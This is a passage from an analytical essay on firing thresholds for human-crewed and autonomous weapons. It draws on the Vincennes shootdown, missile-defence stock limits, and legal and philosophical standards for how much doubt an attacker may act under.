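| **Identity signal** | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only a code of the kind airliners use |
| **Altitude** | Falling | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch |
| **Route** | Off the usual line and apparently moving to attack | Three to four miles off the centre of a 20-mile-wide airway |

The Airbus was in the air for seven minutes. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that it might be a threat, and for most of that time he was directing a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away. One officer called out that it might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, judged the same aircraft harmless,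 but it was not heading for his ship.

Holding fire would have harmed no one, but Rogers couldn't know that. If he expected a missed threat to kill as many people as had died on the Stark, and a mistake to kill 290, he needed to be 89 per cent sure that the aircraft was hostile before firing. If he feared losing a ship with 400 people aboard, the threshold was only 42 per cent. The threshold therefore depended heavily on how much damage he thought an attacker could do, but the investigators wrote far more about identification.

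Fogarty's team believed that the attack on the Stark had influenced Rogers, and listed it among the main grounds for his decision. It does not appear in Rogers's list of the signs he recalled using, though a censor removed one entry. The evidence that the attack affected the fleet as a whole is firmer. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that commanders afterwards received revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. The Stark's own rules had already said that the Navy did not intend to absorb a first attack, so the revision probably changed the emphasis more than it changed what commanders were allowed to do. It made captains more alert to the danger of missing a threat but did not help them recognise an airliner.

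Investigators disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, the threshold for firing was in effect so low that an airliner on that course could hardly have avoided being fired on unless it answered the radio or turned away. The investigators thought the pilots, busy with the climb, were probably not listening to the distress frequency.

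### Interceptors and open ground

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, often holds fire on rockets that are certainly hostile because they are unlikely to hurt anyone. Its radar tracks a rocket after launch, and its software predicts where the rocket will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the battery lets it fall.

Holding fire on rockets bound for fields can save lives by leaving more interceptors for the rockets heading for houses. Suppose a battery has 20 interceptors, each certain to hit, and faces 60 rockets, 15 of which are heading for houses. If it fired at every rocket in order of arrival, it would run out after the first 20. On average, only five of those would have been heading for houses, so ten rockets would hit the town. If it ignored the rockets bound for fields, it could stop all 15 and have five interceptors left.

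An interceptor also costs money, but during an attack it matters more that, once fired, it can't stop a later rocket. The expected loss of firing should include this lost protection. The loss is close to zero when stocks are full and resupply is near, but when stocks are low it can justify letting a dangerous rocket through. For example, a battery might have one interceptor left when a rocket approaches with a 10 per cent chance of killing one person. A second rocket, with a 60 per cent chance of killing one person, has an even chance of arriving before resupply. Firing now prevents 0.1 expected deaths, while saving the interceptor prevents 0.3. The battery should therefore hold fire, though it should fire if the chance of a second rocket were below one in six. Holding fire leaves the people under the first rocket at risk in order to protect others who may never be attacked.

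Such shortages occur in practice. In July 2025 CNN reported, citing unnamed sources, that American forces had fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles, while defending Israel against Iran the month before. That was about a quarter of the American stock. The United States had produced 11 of them the previous year and expected 12 more that year. At that rate, replacing 100 would take over eight years. In January 2026 the manufacturer Lockheed Martin announced an agreement with the US government to raise yearly output of its main Patriot interceptor from about 600 to 2,000 over seven years. Until such increases arrive, a defender has to weigh each shot against a limited stock.

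People who live in places mapped as open ground go unprotected. In 2014, after a rocket killed a Bedouin man in the Negev desert, civil-rights lawyers complained to Israel's Supreme Court about the lack of protection for Bedouin villages that the state does not recognise. The rocket defence system treated such places as open ground. Even when the system predicts the impact point to the metre, holding fire can lead to a death if the map leaves out the people living there.

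### Arkin's argument from self-preservation

A robot may be able to bear some of the risk of holding fire. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives this as his first reason for thinking that robots could one day treat civilians better than soldiers do. He argues that a soldier who is unsure what he is looking at may shoot to protect himself. A robot has no life to protect and its commander can sacrifice it, so it can hold fire until the target is better identified, and fewer civilians should die.

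The claim about soldiers is partly right. Rogers fired to defend his ship, and many shootings at military checkpoints probably have the same cause. But the Stark's crew had the same reason to fire and did not. Some of Arkin's own evidence also counts against self-protection as the explanation. He cites a study of American soldiers in the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions, though historians have since questioned it. He also cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10 per cent of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. The survey linked such behaviour to anger, which a robot would also lack, but that is a separate argument from the one about self-protection.

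Arkin writes that robots "do not need to have self-preservation as a foremost drive", but an armed force may still choose to give them one. A force with a few expensive machines might well program them to shoot early, particularly if it feared that the enemy would capture one and study it. Losing a machine would also mean losing what it was sent to accomplish. Arkin hopes to reduce civilian deaths without making robots less effective than soldiers, but a more cautious robot with the same sensor lets more real targets go.

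The most serious difficulty is that many autonomous weapons protect people. Phalanx guards a ship's crew and Iron Dome guards towns, and these people are not expendable even if the weapon is. Their presence can greatly lower the probability of attack needed to justify firing. Suppose a robot sees someone holding an object that might be a weapon, and we count a wrongful death as a loss of 1 and the robot's destruction as a loss of 0.01. If the robot is alone, it should fire only if it is more than 99 per cent likely that the person is about to attack. If two soldiers are behind the robot and would die in an attack, and each of their deaths also counts as 1, the threshold falls to 33 per cent.

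Arkin's argument is therefore strong for a robot that enters a building ahead of its unit, or a drone searching a road far from its own troops. It is much weaker for missile defence, where autonomous weapons have been in service longest. He can still argue that a machine defending a ship would not panic. He cites the Vincennes as an example of "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress see what they expect to see. Aegis recorded the climb correctly, so software acting on its data would not have classed the Airbus as diving. But the software would still have needed a rule for whether to fire on a silent aircraft ten miles from a crewed ship.

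### Dividing the risk

Any setting of the firing threshold divides risk among soldiers, the civilians they defend and the civilians near the target. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that the main moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly. They are replying to Robert Sparrow, who holds that using such weapons is wrong because nobody could be responsible for their unjust killings. Simpson and Müller compare a weapon to a bridge. If engineers build a bridge to a properly chosen standard and an extraordinary flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller call the required reliability the *tolerance level* and ask how strict it must be for a weapon.

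Their answer relies on comparing policies for 20 million people who each face a one-in-500,000 risk of death, or 40 expected deaths.

| Policy | Effect on risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | Everyone's risk is halved | 20 |
| F | 19 million people face one in 19 million; one million face one in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | Ten million people face none; ten million have their risk halved | 10 |
| H | Everyone faces one in two million | 10 |

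Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die, for the benefit of everyone else. Simpson and Müller reject it because nobody could justify it to that million. Policy G is unequal too, but it makes everyone safer. They think autonomous weapons can resemble G. The attacker's soldiers would be the group that faces no risk, and civilians near the target would be the other group. Policy H would be fairer, but they argue it isn't available, because a robot removes the soldier's risk entirely but cannot remove the civilian's.

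They set two conditions. The risk to civilians near the target must be lower than it would be from an all-human force, and it must be as low as the technology allows. They therefore reject the view that soldiers may make themselves safer by putting enemy civilians in more danger. They accept that it is an open question whether robots would lower the risk to civilians. Arkin expects that robots would, while the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects the opposite.

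The second condition needs a limit, because a weapon that never fires poses the lowest risk. Simpson and Müller presumably mean the lowest risk at which the weapon still does its job, but then someone has to decide how much of the job to give up for each civilian spared, which is the loss ratio again. Their comparison also leaves out the civilians whom a weapon defends. The next table uses invented figures, in deaths per year, for a checkpoint on the road into a town.

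| | Soldiers at the checkpoint | Townspeople behind it | Innocent drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human crew** | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| **Machine, low threshold** | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| **Machine, medium threshold** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Machine, high threshold** | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The low threshold fails the first condition, because more drivers die than with a human crew. The high threshold has the fewest deaths in total and is the safest for drivers, so the two conditions favour it. But it doubles the risk to the townspeople, who can make the same complaint as the unlucky million under policy F. The medium threshold leaves nobody worse off than before, but one more person dies each year than under the high threshold, so someone who counts only deaths will prefer the high one. On Simpson and Müller's reasoning about fairness, the medium threshold seems easier to defend, provided that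 deaths from a shot and deaths from an attack that nobody stopped count equally, which many people would dispute.

The baseline also matters here, because an all-human force might not have gone to the checkpoint at all if its commanders thought the post too dangerous. Suppose an army using soldiers would carry out ten operations a year near a village, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a given villager. Using robots halves the risk per operation, but because no soldiers are in danger, the army carries out 30 a year. The villager's yearly risk rises from about 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, even though each operation is safer. A comparison that is fair to the villager therefore has to cover the whole campaign.

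People near the target can also bear burdens that make it safer for others to hold fire. After the Vincennes incident, Fogarty proposed telling Iran that American ships would presume aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iranian airspace harmless only if they flew above 25,000 feet. Small aircraft and helicopters would be exempt if they announced themselves by radio. Flight 655 had clearance to 14,000 feet on a route of 123 nautical miles, so a similar flight obeying the rule would have had to climb much higher for a short trip. The rule would have given the ships a simple test, but Iranian airlines would have used more fuel, their passengers would have spent more time in the air, and those passengers could have been shot down if a crew forgot the rule. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, rejected the proposal because the government was already taking the matter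 up through the international civil aviation body.

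## How much doubt the law of war allows

The law of war limits how unsure an attacker may be, whatever losses a commander or designer puts into the firing formula. Attackers may strike only *military objectives*, meaning people they may lawfully target, such as enemy soldiers, and objects that contribute to the enemy's military action. The main treaty covers uncertain cases in two sentences, neither of which sets a numerical limit on doubt.

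### Two articles on doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, binds more than 170 states, though not the United States. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is being used to make an effective contribution to military action, "it shall be presumed ...". In both cases the default is to hold fire. Admiral Crowe thought Flight 655 would have kept the label "unidentified assumed hostile", which applies the opposite default.

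Read literally, the articles forbid an attack whenever any doubt remains. Few military lawyers accept that reading, because soldiers are rarely free of doubt. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue that it would contradict how states have always fought. They conclude that an attacker may sometimes strike despite some doubt, which leaves open how much doubt is allowed.

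The delegates who drafted the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 had chances to define "doubt". Australia proposed presuming a person to be a civilian until "his status is otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed ending the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference adopted neither proposal. Some delegates also wanted an exception for objects in "contact zones", where opposing forces meet, because they thought soldiers there would ignore a rule that put them in danger. The conference did not adopt that either, although its rapporteur warned against requiring something "we know in advance is unlikely to be lived up to". The delegates disagreed about how much danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians, and leaving "doubt" undefined probably made it easier for both sides to accept the text.

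The drafters made one change to the article on people, replacing "presumed" with "considered". Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at the US Military Academy at West Point, think the change matters. They think a presumption belongs in a courtroom, with burdens and standards of proof, whereas the drafters wanted a rule a soldier could apply quickly. An early commentary by three participants in the conference found no difference in meaning, and neither reading establishes how much doubt should stop a soldier from attacking.

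Nasu and Watts read the article on objects as leaving out means of transport and communication facilities, because these do not serve civilians alone. If they are right, the school bus that Trumbull's hypothetical drone mistakes for an armoured vehicle might be protected in cases of doubt mainly because of the children aboard. Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other kinds of object, which seems the safer assumption for weapon designers.

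Lawyers agree that speculation is not enough and that an attacker needs some information indicating that the target is a military objective. Even governments that dispute the rest of the rule accept this very low standard.

### Substantial doubt, reasonable certainty and near certainty

Governments and the ICRC have tried to say more. Schmitt and Schauss collect the main formulas.

| Standard | Where it comes from | What it requires |
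|---|---|---|
| **Substantial doubt** | British military manual, based on a 1998 statement about the Protocol | Treat a person as a civilian if substantial doubt remains after assessing the available information |
| **Reasonable certainty** | US rules of engagement in Afghanistan and Iraq, under the name "positive identification" | Be reasonably certain that the target is a legitimate military target |
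| **Near certainty** | 2013 US policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields | Be nearly certain of the target, and that no non-combatant will be injured or killed |
| **Contextual test** | 2009 ICRC guidance on civilians who take part in fighting | Reach the certainty that the circumstances reasonably allow |

The British standard describes the doubt that rules out an attack, while the two American standards describe the certainty that permits one. An attacker with moderate doubt could therefore meet the British standard but not the American ones. The British manual adds that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or "preserve the military situation", so the same evidence might justify firing when a unit is in danger but not when it is safe.

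The ICRC's test depends on the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people and objects. Under Norway's manual, attackers similarly weigh their doubt against the consequences of not attacking. In 2003 judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a different approach in the case of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. They held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, in the attacker's circumstances, to believe that the person is a combatant.

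The two American standards come from policy. A government may set stricter rules for its forces than the law requires, and can later relax them. Schmitt and Schauss complain that the phrase "positive identification" has misled soldiers into thinking that the law itself fixes a level of certainty.

None of these standards includes a percentage. If "near certainty" meant a firing threshold of 95 per cent, the loss ratio would be 19, and at 99 per cent it would be 99. Two officers could therefore both honestly claim to be following the 2013 policy while one gave mistaken deaths about five times as much weight as the other.

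### The American position since 2023

When the US Department of Defense first published its Law of War Manual in 2015, it denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. Customary law consists of rules that bind states through general practice, whether or not they have joined a treaty. The Department argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than is possible in war, and feared that it would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Academics and politicians criticised this position for years, and in July 2023 the Department reversed it, as *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) explains.

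Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. To attack, commanders need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is a military objective, but the Manual sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". They may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce civilian harm. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Speculation is not enough, so the Manual rules out, for example, attacking a man when the attacker knows only that he is of military age.

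Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser to the US Army's lawyers, welcomed the revision in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries by military lawyers and scholars. He thinks it corrects a legal error and describes what American forces already did. Nasu and Watts object that it goes further than the Protocol, which presumes people and objects to be civilian only in cases of doubt. They argue that the new Manual has soldiers begin by treating everything around them as civilian, which could make them hesitate.

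Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army intelligence officer, raises a more basic problem in his contribution to the series, which is that the Manual doesn't make clear what it takes to overcome the presumption. A jury told to presume a defendant innocent also needs to know how much evidence it takes to convict. The Manual lets a commander's good faith overcome the presumption, but good faith normally concerns what a person honestly believes, while reasonableness concerns whether the facts support the belief. Corn asks what happens to a commander who sincerely makes a judgement that no reasonable commander would have made. The Manual mentions both ideas, so a court would probably look at the facts as well as the commander's sincerity, but Corn is right that the drafters could have made this plain.

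The July 2023 revision appears to be the latest change to this part of the Manual. Since then, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has dismantled the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*. The programme, begun in 2022, provided for a centre to collect data on strikes and for advisers in the regional commands. A Pentagon spokesperson told ProPublica that the Department still considers civilian protection in all phases of planning. It is unclear how much of the 2013 "near certainty" policy still applies.

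In August 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that American strikes in Yemen had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, and claimed a strong record of compliance with the law of war, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) rejects that claim and calls for war-crimes investigations into two of the Yemen strikes, on a port and a migrant detention centre. It also calls for an investigation of a 2026 strike that reportedly killed more than 150 people, mostly children, at a primary school in Iran. Death tolls alone cannot show whether an attacker misidentified a target or identified it correctly and killed people nearby. A rule based on "available information" gives less protection when fewer people are collecting that information.

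### Corn's four tiers

Corn had earlier tried to supply the missing standard in *Targeting, Command Judgement, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (2012). He borrowed from American constitutional law, under which police need stronger grounds for a more serious intrusion. They can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, but they need probable cause to make an arrest. Under Corn's standard, an attacker likewise needs stronger grounds when a mistaken attack would have worse consequences. Schmitt and Schauss summarise the standard as four levels.

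| Target | Information required |
|---|---|
| Military personnel and equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects normally used for civilian purposes | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in the fighting | Preponderance (more likely than not) |
| Unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities | Clear and convincing proof |

The first two levels look alarmingly low. American courts do not require probable cause to mean "more likely than not", so an attacker might meet Corn's standard for a house that was probably civilian. The tiers make more sense as amounts of evidence than as final probabilities. Weak evidence can be enough where most possible targets are military. Suppose that 19 out of 20 vehicles on a stretch of front line are military. If a vehicle shows a sign twice as common among military vehicles as among civilian ones, the probability that it is military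 rises to 97 per cent. In a town where the enemy uses one house in 20, reaching the same probability would take a sign about 720 times as common among houses in military use as among the others.

Corn allows for context, but four levels cannot capture much of it. "Probable cause" is far too weak a standard for that house, so the second level would have to be much stricter in a town than in an abandoned village. Still, a weapon designer would find four levels tied to types of target and place easier to program than a general duty to be reasonable.

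### Schmitt and Schauss's inequality

Schmitt and Schauss reject fixed levels. They argue that a more valuable target justifies accepting more uncertainty, much as a greater military advantage can justify more incidental civilian harm under the rule of proportionality. They express the idea as an inequality, which an attack must satisfy to be lawful:

**V(DE) × P(DE) > V(UH) × P(UH)**

V(DE) is the value of the desired effect and P(DE) the probability of achieving it. V(UH) is the value placed on the unintended harm if the target turns out to be a civilian or civilian object, and P(UH) is the probability of that harm. Each probability has components:

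- **P(DE) = P(TI) × P(KD) × N(KD)**
- **P(UH) = P(TM) × P(KD)**

P(TI) is the probability that the attacker has identified the target correctly, and P(TM) is the probability of misidentification, so the two add up to one. P(KD) is the probability that the attack kills the person or damages the object as intended. N(KD), the nexus, measures how far that death or damage would produce the effect the attacker wants.

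Schmitt and Schauss illustrate the components with an insurgent commander who may be in a certain building. Live video of him walking in gives a higher P(TI) than an informant's report from several days ago. P(KD) depends on the weapon, where he is in the building and whether the walls are wood or concrete. The nexus depends on what his death would achieve. It is low if his group would soon find an equally good leader, unless the attacker only needs a few days of confusion. The value is that of the effect, not the target itself, so destroying a communications centre is worth less if the enemy has a backup.

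Suppose the chance of death or damage is 0.9 and the nexus is 0.7. If the attacker is 80 per cent sure of the identification, the probability of the desired effect, P(DE), is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504, and the probability of harm from a mistake, P(UH), is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The attack passes if the desired effect is worth more than 0.18/0.504, or about 0.36, times the harm from a mistake. If the attacker is only 30 per cent sure, P(DE) falls to 0.189 and P(UH) rises to 0.63. The attack can still pass, but the effect must be worth more than 3.33 times the harm.

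| Certainty of identification | Value the effect must exceed, as a multiple of the mistaken harm |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.014 |
| 95% | 0.075 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 1.43 |
| 30% | 3.33 |
| 10% | 12.9 |
| 1% | 141 |

The chance of death or damage does not affect these figures, because it appears on both sides and cancels out. This leaves the firing threshold from decision theory, where the loss from a false engagement is V(UH) and the loss from a missed threat is the value of the effect, reduced by the nexus.

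For buildings, the chance of destroying the target may not cancel out. An attacker who thinks a building is a hardened bunker might expect a bomb to have only a 50 per cent chance of destroying it if it is one, but a 90 per cent chance if it is an ordinary house. At 80 per cent certainty, the effect would have to be worth 0.64 of the mistaken harm, up from 0.36.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the inequality as a calculation. They say nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically or work out its probability precisely, and that reducing targeting to "mechanical deterministic calculations" would "badly distort" their intent. They describe the inequality as a framework for thinking and leave commanders to judge when they are sure enough. Putting numbers into it is still a fair way to test the reasoning, because a commander who follows that reasoning by instinct will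 lean toward the same decisions.

### Whether the scale needs a floor

The bottom rows of the table are hard to accept. Suppose an insurgent leader is in one of ten identical houses, the other nine are family homes, and the attacker has no idea which one he is in. Each house has a 10 per cent chance of being the right one. If killing him is worth 13 times the harm of hitting a family, a strike on any of the houses would satisfy the inequality, even if the attacker bombed all ten at once.

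Other rules would count against the attack, above all the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The inequality leaves out that duty because it compares attacking now with not attacking at all. The ban on speculation helps less than one might expect, because the attacker has good evidence that the leader is in one of the houses. The 10 per cent estimate is therefore well founded, even though the probability is far too low to justify an attack.

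Requiring belief is a better safeguard. An attacker who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a man is a fighter does not honestly believe that he is one. Both the Galić judgment and the revised Manual require such a belief, which seems to put the minimum above 50 per cent. The legal scholar Adil Haque also requires at least reasonable belief. In 2016 Schmitt, writing with Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status whenever most of the evidence pointed to a civilian or the officer was not "fairly confident" of the target. He quotes this proposal in his 2023 commentary, where he also repeats that more valuable targets permit more uncertainty. The two positions are consistent only if the sliding scale has a minimum level of certainty, and an attack at 30 per cent would fall below the one he proposed in 2016.

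A floor on certainty is also useful in practice because attackers estimate the value of their own targets. At 80 per cent certainty, an effect worth 0.36 of the harm from a mistaken attack is just enough to justify attacking. If a planner overrates that effect tenfold, the required certainty drops to 28 per cent. A floor limits the damage from such overestimates.

The hardest case for a floor is an attack already under way. A truck with two people in it speeds towards a barracks where 100 soldiers are asleep. The guards think there is a 30 per cent chance that it carries a bomb, and they have no time to give a warning. If they count only lives, stopping a bomb does 50 times as much good as a mistake does harm, and under the inequality they could fire at any probability above about 3 per cent. Few armies would order them to wait until a bomb was more likely than not, and the British exception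 for protecting troops seems intended for such cases. But a 3 per cent threshold would also let guards shoot at most drivers who were lost or in a hurry.

The most defensible rule is probably a sliding scale of required certainty that always stays above 50 per cent for planned attacks, with a lower minimum for stopping an apparent attack when there is no time to learn more. The treaty does not contain this rule, but the rule fits the belief requirement and the weight the ICRC gives to urgency, and it would prohibit bombing the ten houses.

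### A number for the designer

A soldier can obey an instruction to be reasonably certain without deciding what percentage that means, but software that fires when a score passes a cut-off needs a specific number. Trumbull gives no acceptable error rate for his drone, Schmitt and Schauss decline to name a threshold, and the Manual states that there is no fixed one. *Autonomy and uncertainty* (2016) identifies a more basic question that the debate had neglected, which is whether international law sets any standards at all for designing, testing and authorising such weapons.

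Some of the existing rules can be written into software. The weapon should hold fire on a contact that matches nothing in the target profile. A profile that selects men of military age, without any other sign that they are fighters, would be unlawful however accurately the software recognised them. A designer can also program the weapon so that no commander can set it to attack contacts that are probably civilian.

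Above the floor, the designer lacks most of the information the law treats as relevant. Suppose the team assumes that destroying a tank is worth 0.075 of the harm from hitting a civilian vehicle. With a nexus of 0.7, the threshold is 95 per cent. But destroying a tank that is leading an assault may be worth ten times as much, and destroying one that is retreating may be worth a tenth. On Schmitt and Schauss's reasoning, the weapon should require at least 66 per cent certainty to fire at the first tank and more than 99 per cent to fire at the second. A weapon fixed at 95 per cent is therefore too strict for the first and too lax for the second. The commander could adjust the setting before launch, but would also have to come up with a number, and the tank's situation might change while the weapon was in the air.

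The requirement of an honest belief is also hard to apply when nobody knows which object the weapon will attack. The software has no beliefs, and the commander has never seen the target. William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former deputy head of the Royal Air Force's legal services, suggests that the duty of good faith applies to everyone who buys, tests, develops, installs, activates or monitors such a system. The belief would then have to concern a whole class of attacks, for example that anything this weapon strikes in this valley tonight will almost certainly be a tank. An engineer could test that claim, at least for conditions like those in the valley, but someone would still have to decide how much error "almost certainly" allows. A team that sets the software's threshold at 95 per cent accepts that one in 20 contacts at that threshold may be civilian. Under the Manual that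 might count as "some doubt", which commanders may accept, but the British government has never said whether it would be "substantial".

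## Whether killing by mistake is worse than failing to protect

A designer who sets the firing threshold at 95 per cent treats a false engagement as 19 times as bad as a missed threat. If either error would lead to the death of one innocent person, the designer needs to justify that ratio. The usual justification is that killing a person is worse than failing to save one. Philosophers disagree about whether that is true, how much worse killing is, and what follows for someone who is unsure whom he is about to kill.

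### Doing and allowing harm

A person *does* harm by bringing it about and *allows* harm by failing to prevent something that would have happened anyway. Holding a swimmer's head under water is doing harm, and staying on the beach while he drowns is allowing it. *Deontologists* think that an act can be wrong even if it has the best outcome. Seth Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* lists among their typical commitments the view that duties not to harm are more demanding than duties to help. One of its examples is killing an innocent person whose organs could save five others. *Consequentialists*, who judge acts by their outcomes, have more trouble explaining why that is wrong.

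In a false engagement, the people who use the weapon kill someone, whereas in a missed threat they fail to stop the enemy from killing. This distinction adds a weight to one side of the firing formula. If killing a person is w times worse than letting one die, the loss ratio is w multiplied by the number killed in a false engagement and divided by the number who die if a threat gets through. At the power station described earlier, a false engagement would kill four people in a helicopter, and a missed drone would kill ten workers.

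| Weight on killing (w) | Loss ratio | Firing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.800 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.952 |

The distinction gives the direction of the adjustment but not its size. Someone who would refuse to kill one person to save five, but would do it to save a thousand, has a w somewhere between 5 and 1,000. With one life at stake on each side, the threshold is then between 83.3 and 99.9 per cent. Even the lower figure may be too high for weapons, because the organ case involves using someone's body as a resource, and many people find that worse than shooting someone by mistake.

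One argument for the distinction is that everyone can always obey a duty not to kill, while a duty to save everyone would never end. Another is that the helicopter crew keeps its full claim to be left alone even if its death would make other people safer. The workers can answer that they have done nothing wrong either, and that an air-defence crew is more like a lifeguard than a passer-by because it has taken on the job of protecting them. The second reply lowers w, but not to one, since even a lifeguard may not drown one bather to save another.

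Lazar also argues that ignorance can remove a duty to save someone but not the duty not to kill them. A phone call from you could save someone who will otherwise die in the next five minutes, but you have no duty to make it because you can't know whom to call. If you kill someone by accident, however, he thinks you have breached a duty to that person even if you had no way of knowing, though you may be fully excused. On this view, a defender does no wrong by failing to stop a missile that no sensor could have detected, but one who mistakenly shoots down a medical helicopter after taking every reasonable care has still wronged the crew and may owe their families an apology or compensation.

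### Haque's deontological targeting

Most armies and legal scholars favour some form of balancing, in which the certainty an attacker needs depends on what is at stake. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues against this in three steps:

1. Balancing ignores the moral difference between killing and letting die, and between killing civilians intentionally and killing them unintentionally.
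2. It would therefore sometimes let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians.
3. No acceptable rule could permit that, so balancing has to go.

Balancing can go wrong if it only counts lives. Suppose a patrol sees three armed men outside a village where farmers carry rifles against thieves. The soldiers know that exactly one of the men is a fighter and that he will kill three people that night unless they stop him, but they cannot tell which man he is. If every innocent death counts equally, shooting one man at random takes two-thirds of an innocent life on average and saves one. Shooting all three kills two farmers and saves three people, so this crude form of balancing favors shooting them all, even though the soldiers know that most of them are innocent.

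Haque proposes a rule called "deontological targeting", under which a soldier may not intentionally kill anyone he believes to be a civilian or does not reasonably believe to be a combatant. This is a minimum, and no military gain overrides it. Under this rule, the patrol must hold fire because it does not reasonably believe that any particular man is a combatant.

Above the minimum, the certainty required still depends on how bad each error would be, but the soldier must also give weight to the difference between killing and letting die. Haque gives no figures for this, so the next table uses assumed ones: reasonable belief requires more than 50 per cent certainty, and killing is five times as bad as letting die.

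| Deaths from a missed threat, per person killed by a mistake | Certainty needed if all deaths count equally | Certainty needed with the weight and the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |

Haque sets his strictest standard for targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat. Except in rare cases, he requires conclusive reason to believe that the target is a combatant. This standard would apply to a drone strike on a named man travelling to a wedding, but not to a soldier shooting back under fire.

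Under the second half of Haque's account, "deontological precaution", soldiers must take as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty. They must then take further precautions unless these would raise the risk to themselves substantially more than they would lower the risk to civilians. If walking closer to the three men raises a soldier's risk of death by 1 in 1,000 and lowers a farmer's by 5 in 1,000, the soldiers should walk closer. Soldiers who are unwilling or unable to do all this must hold fire. An uncrewed weapon operating far from its own troops has nobody aboard who could die, so Haque's rule would require it to take nearly any precaution that lowers the risk to civilians. This supports Arkin's hope for robots that wait.

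The minimum can lead to more deaths when an attack may already be under way. In the earlier example of the truck with a 30 per cent chance of carrying a bomb, the guards must not shoot the two people inside under Haque's rule, even though holding fire would result in the deaths of 30 of the 100 sleeping soldiers on average. Some people will accept this as what it means to have a right not to be killed, but many will think the rule goes too far.

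### Ferzan's objections

The legal philosopher Kimberly Ferzan agrees that there should be a minimum but wants to base it on evidence. In *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), she proposes a *preponderance of the evidence* standard, under which the evidence must make it more likely than not that the target is a combatant. She thinks a rule about beliefs raises both conceptual and practical problems. For example, two soldiers may watch the same man through the same binoculars, and only the more confident one may believe that he is a fighter. If that belief is reasonable, Haque's rule lets that soldier fire and forbids the other. A standard of evidence treats them alike because they have seen the same thing. It also suits software, which can at least calculate a probability.

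The two standards can lead to different conclusions. Suppose two of the three armed men are fighters. The evidence makes it 67 per cent likely that the man on the left is one, so he meets Ferzan's standard. It is less clear that the patrol reasonably believes he is a fighter, since its only evidence is a ratio that applies equally to each man. The belief standard seems to capture something important here, because if the patrol shot all three on the grounds that each was probably a fighter, it would be certain to kill a farmer.

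Ferzan also thinks that a preponderance strikes the right balance between the values at stake, provided that the number of people on each side doesn't count. In the firing formula, the threshold is 50 per cent when both errors are equally bad. Leaving out the numbers means that 100 sleeping soldiers do not count for more than the driver of the truck.

Her second objection is that Haque counts the difference between killing and letting die twice. She seems to mean that a minimum already protects the target against the claims of people whom his death might save, so adding a weight above the minimum uses the same reason again. This is fair if the minimum already reflects that reason in full and the weight pushes the required certainty above it. But when one life is at stake on each side, a minimum of 50 per cent does not reflect the difference at all, because counting all deaths equally would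 give the same figure. The weight then raises the threshold to 83 per cent, and the difference is counted once. When a missed threat would kill 20 people, the weighted formula gives 20 per cent, so the minimum alone sets the threshold. A rule that takes whichever figure is higher can therefore avoid double counting.

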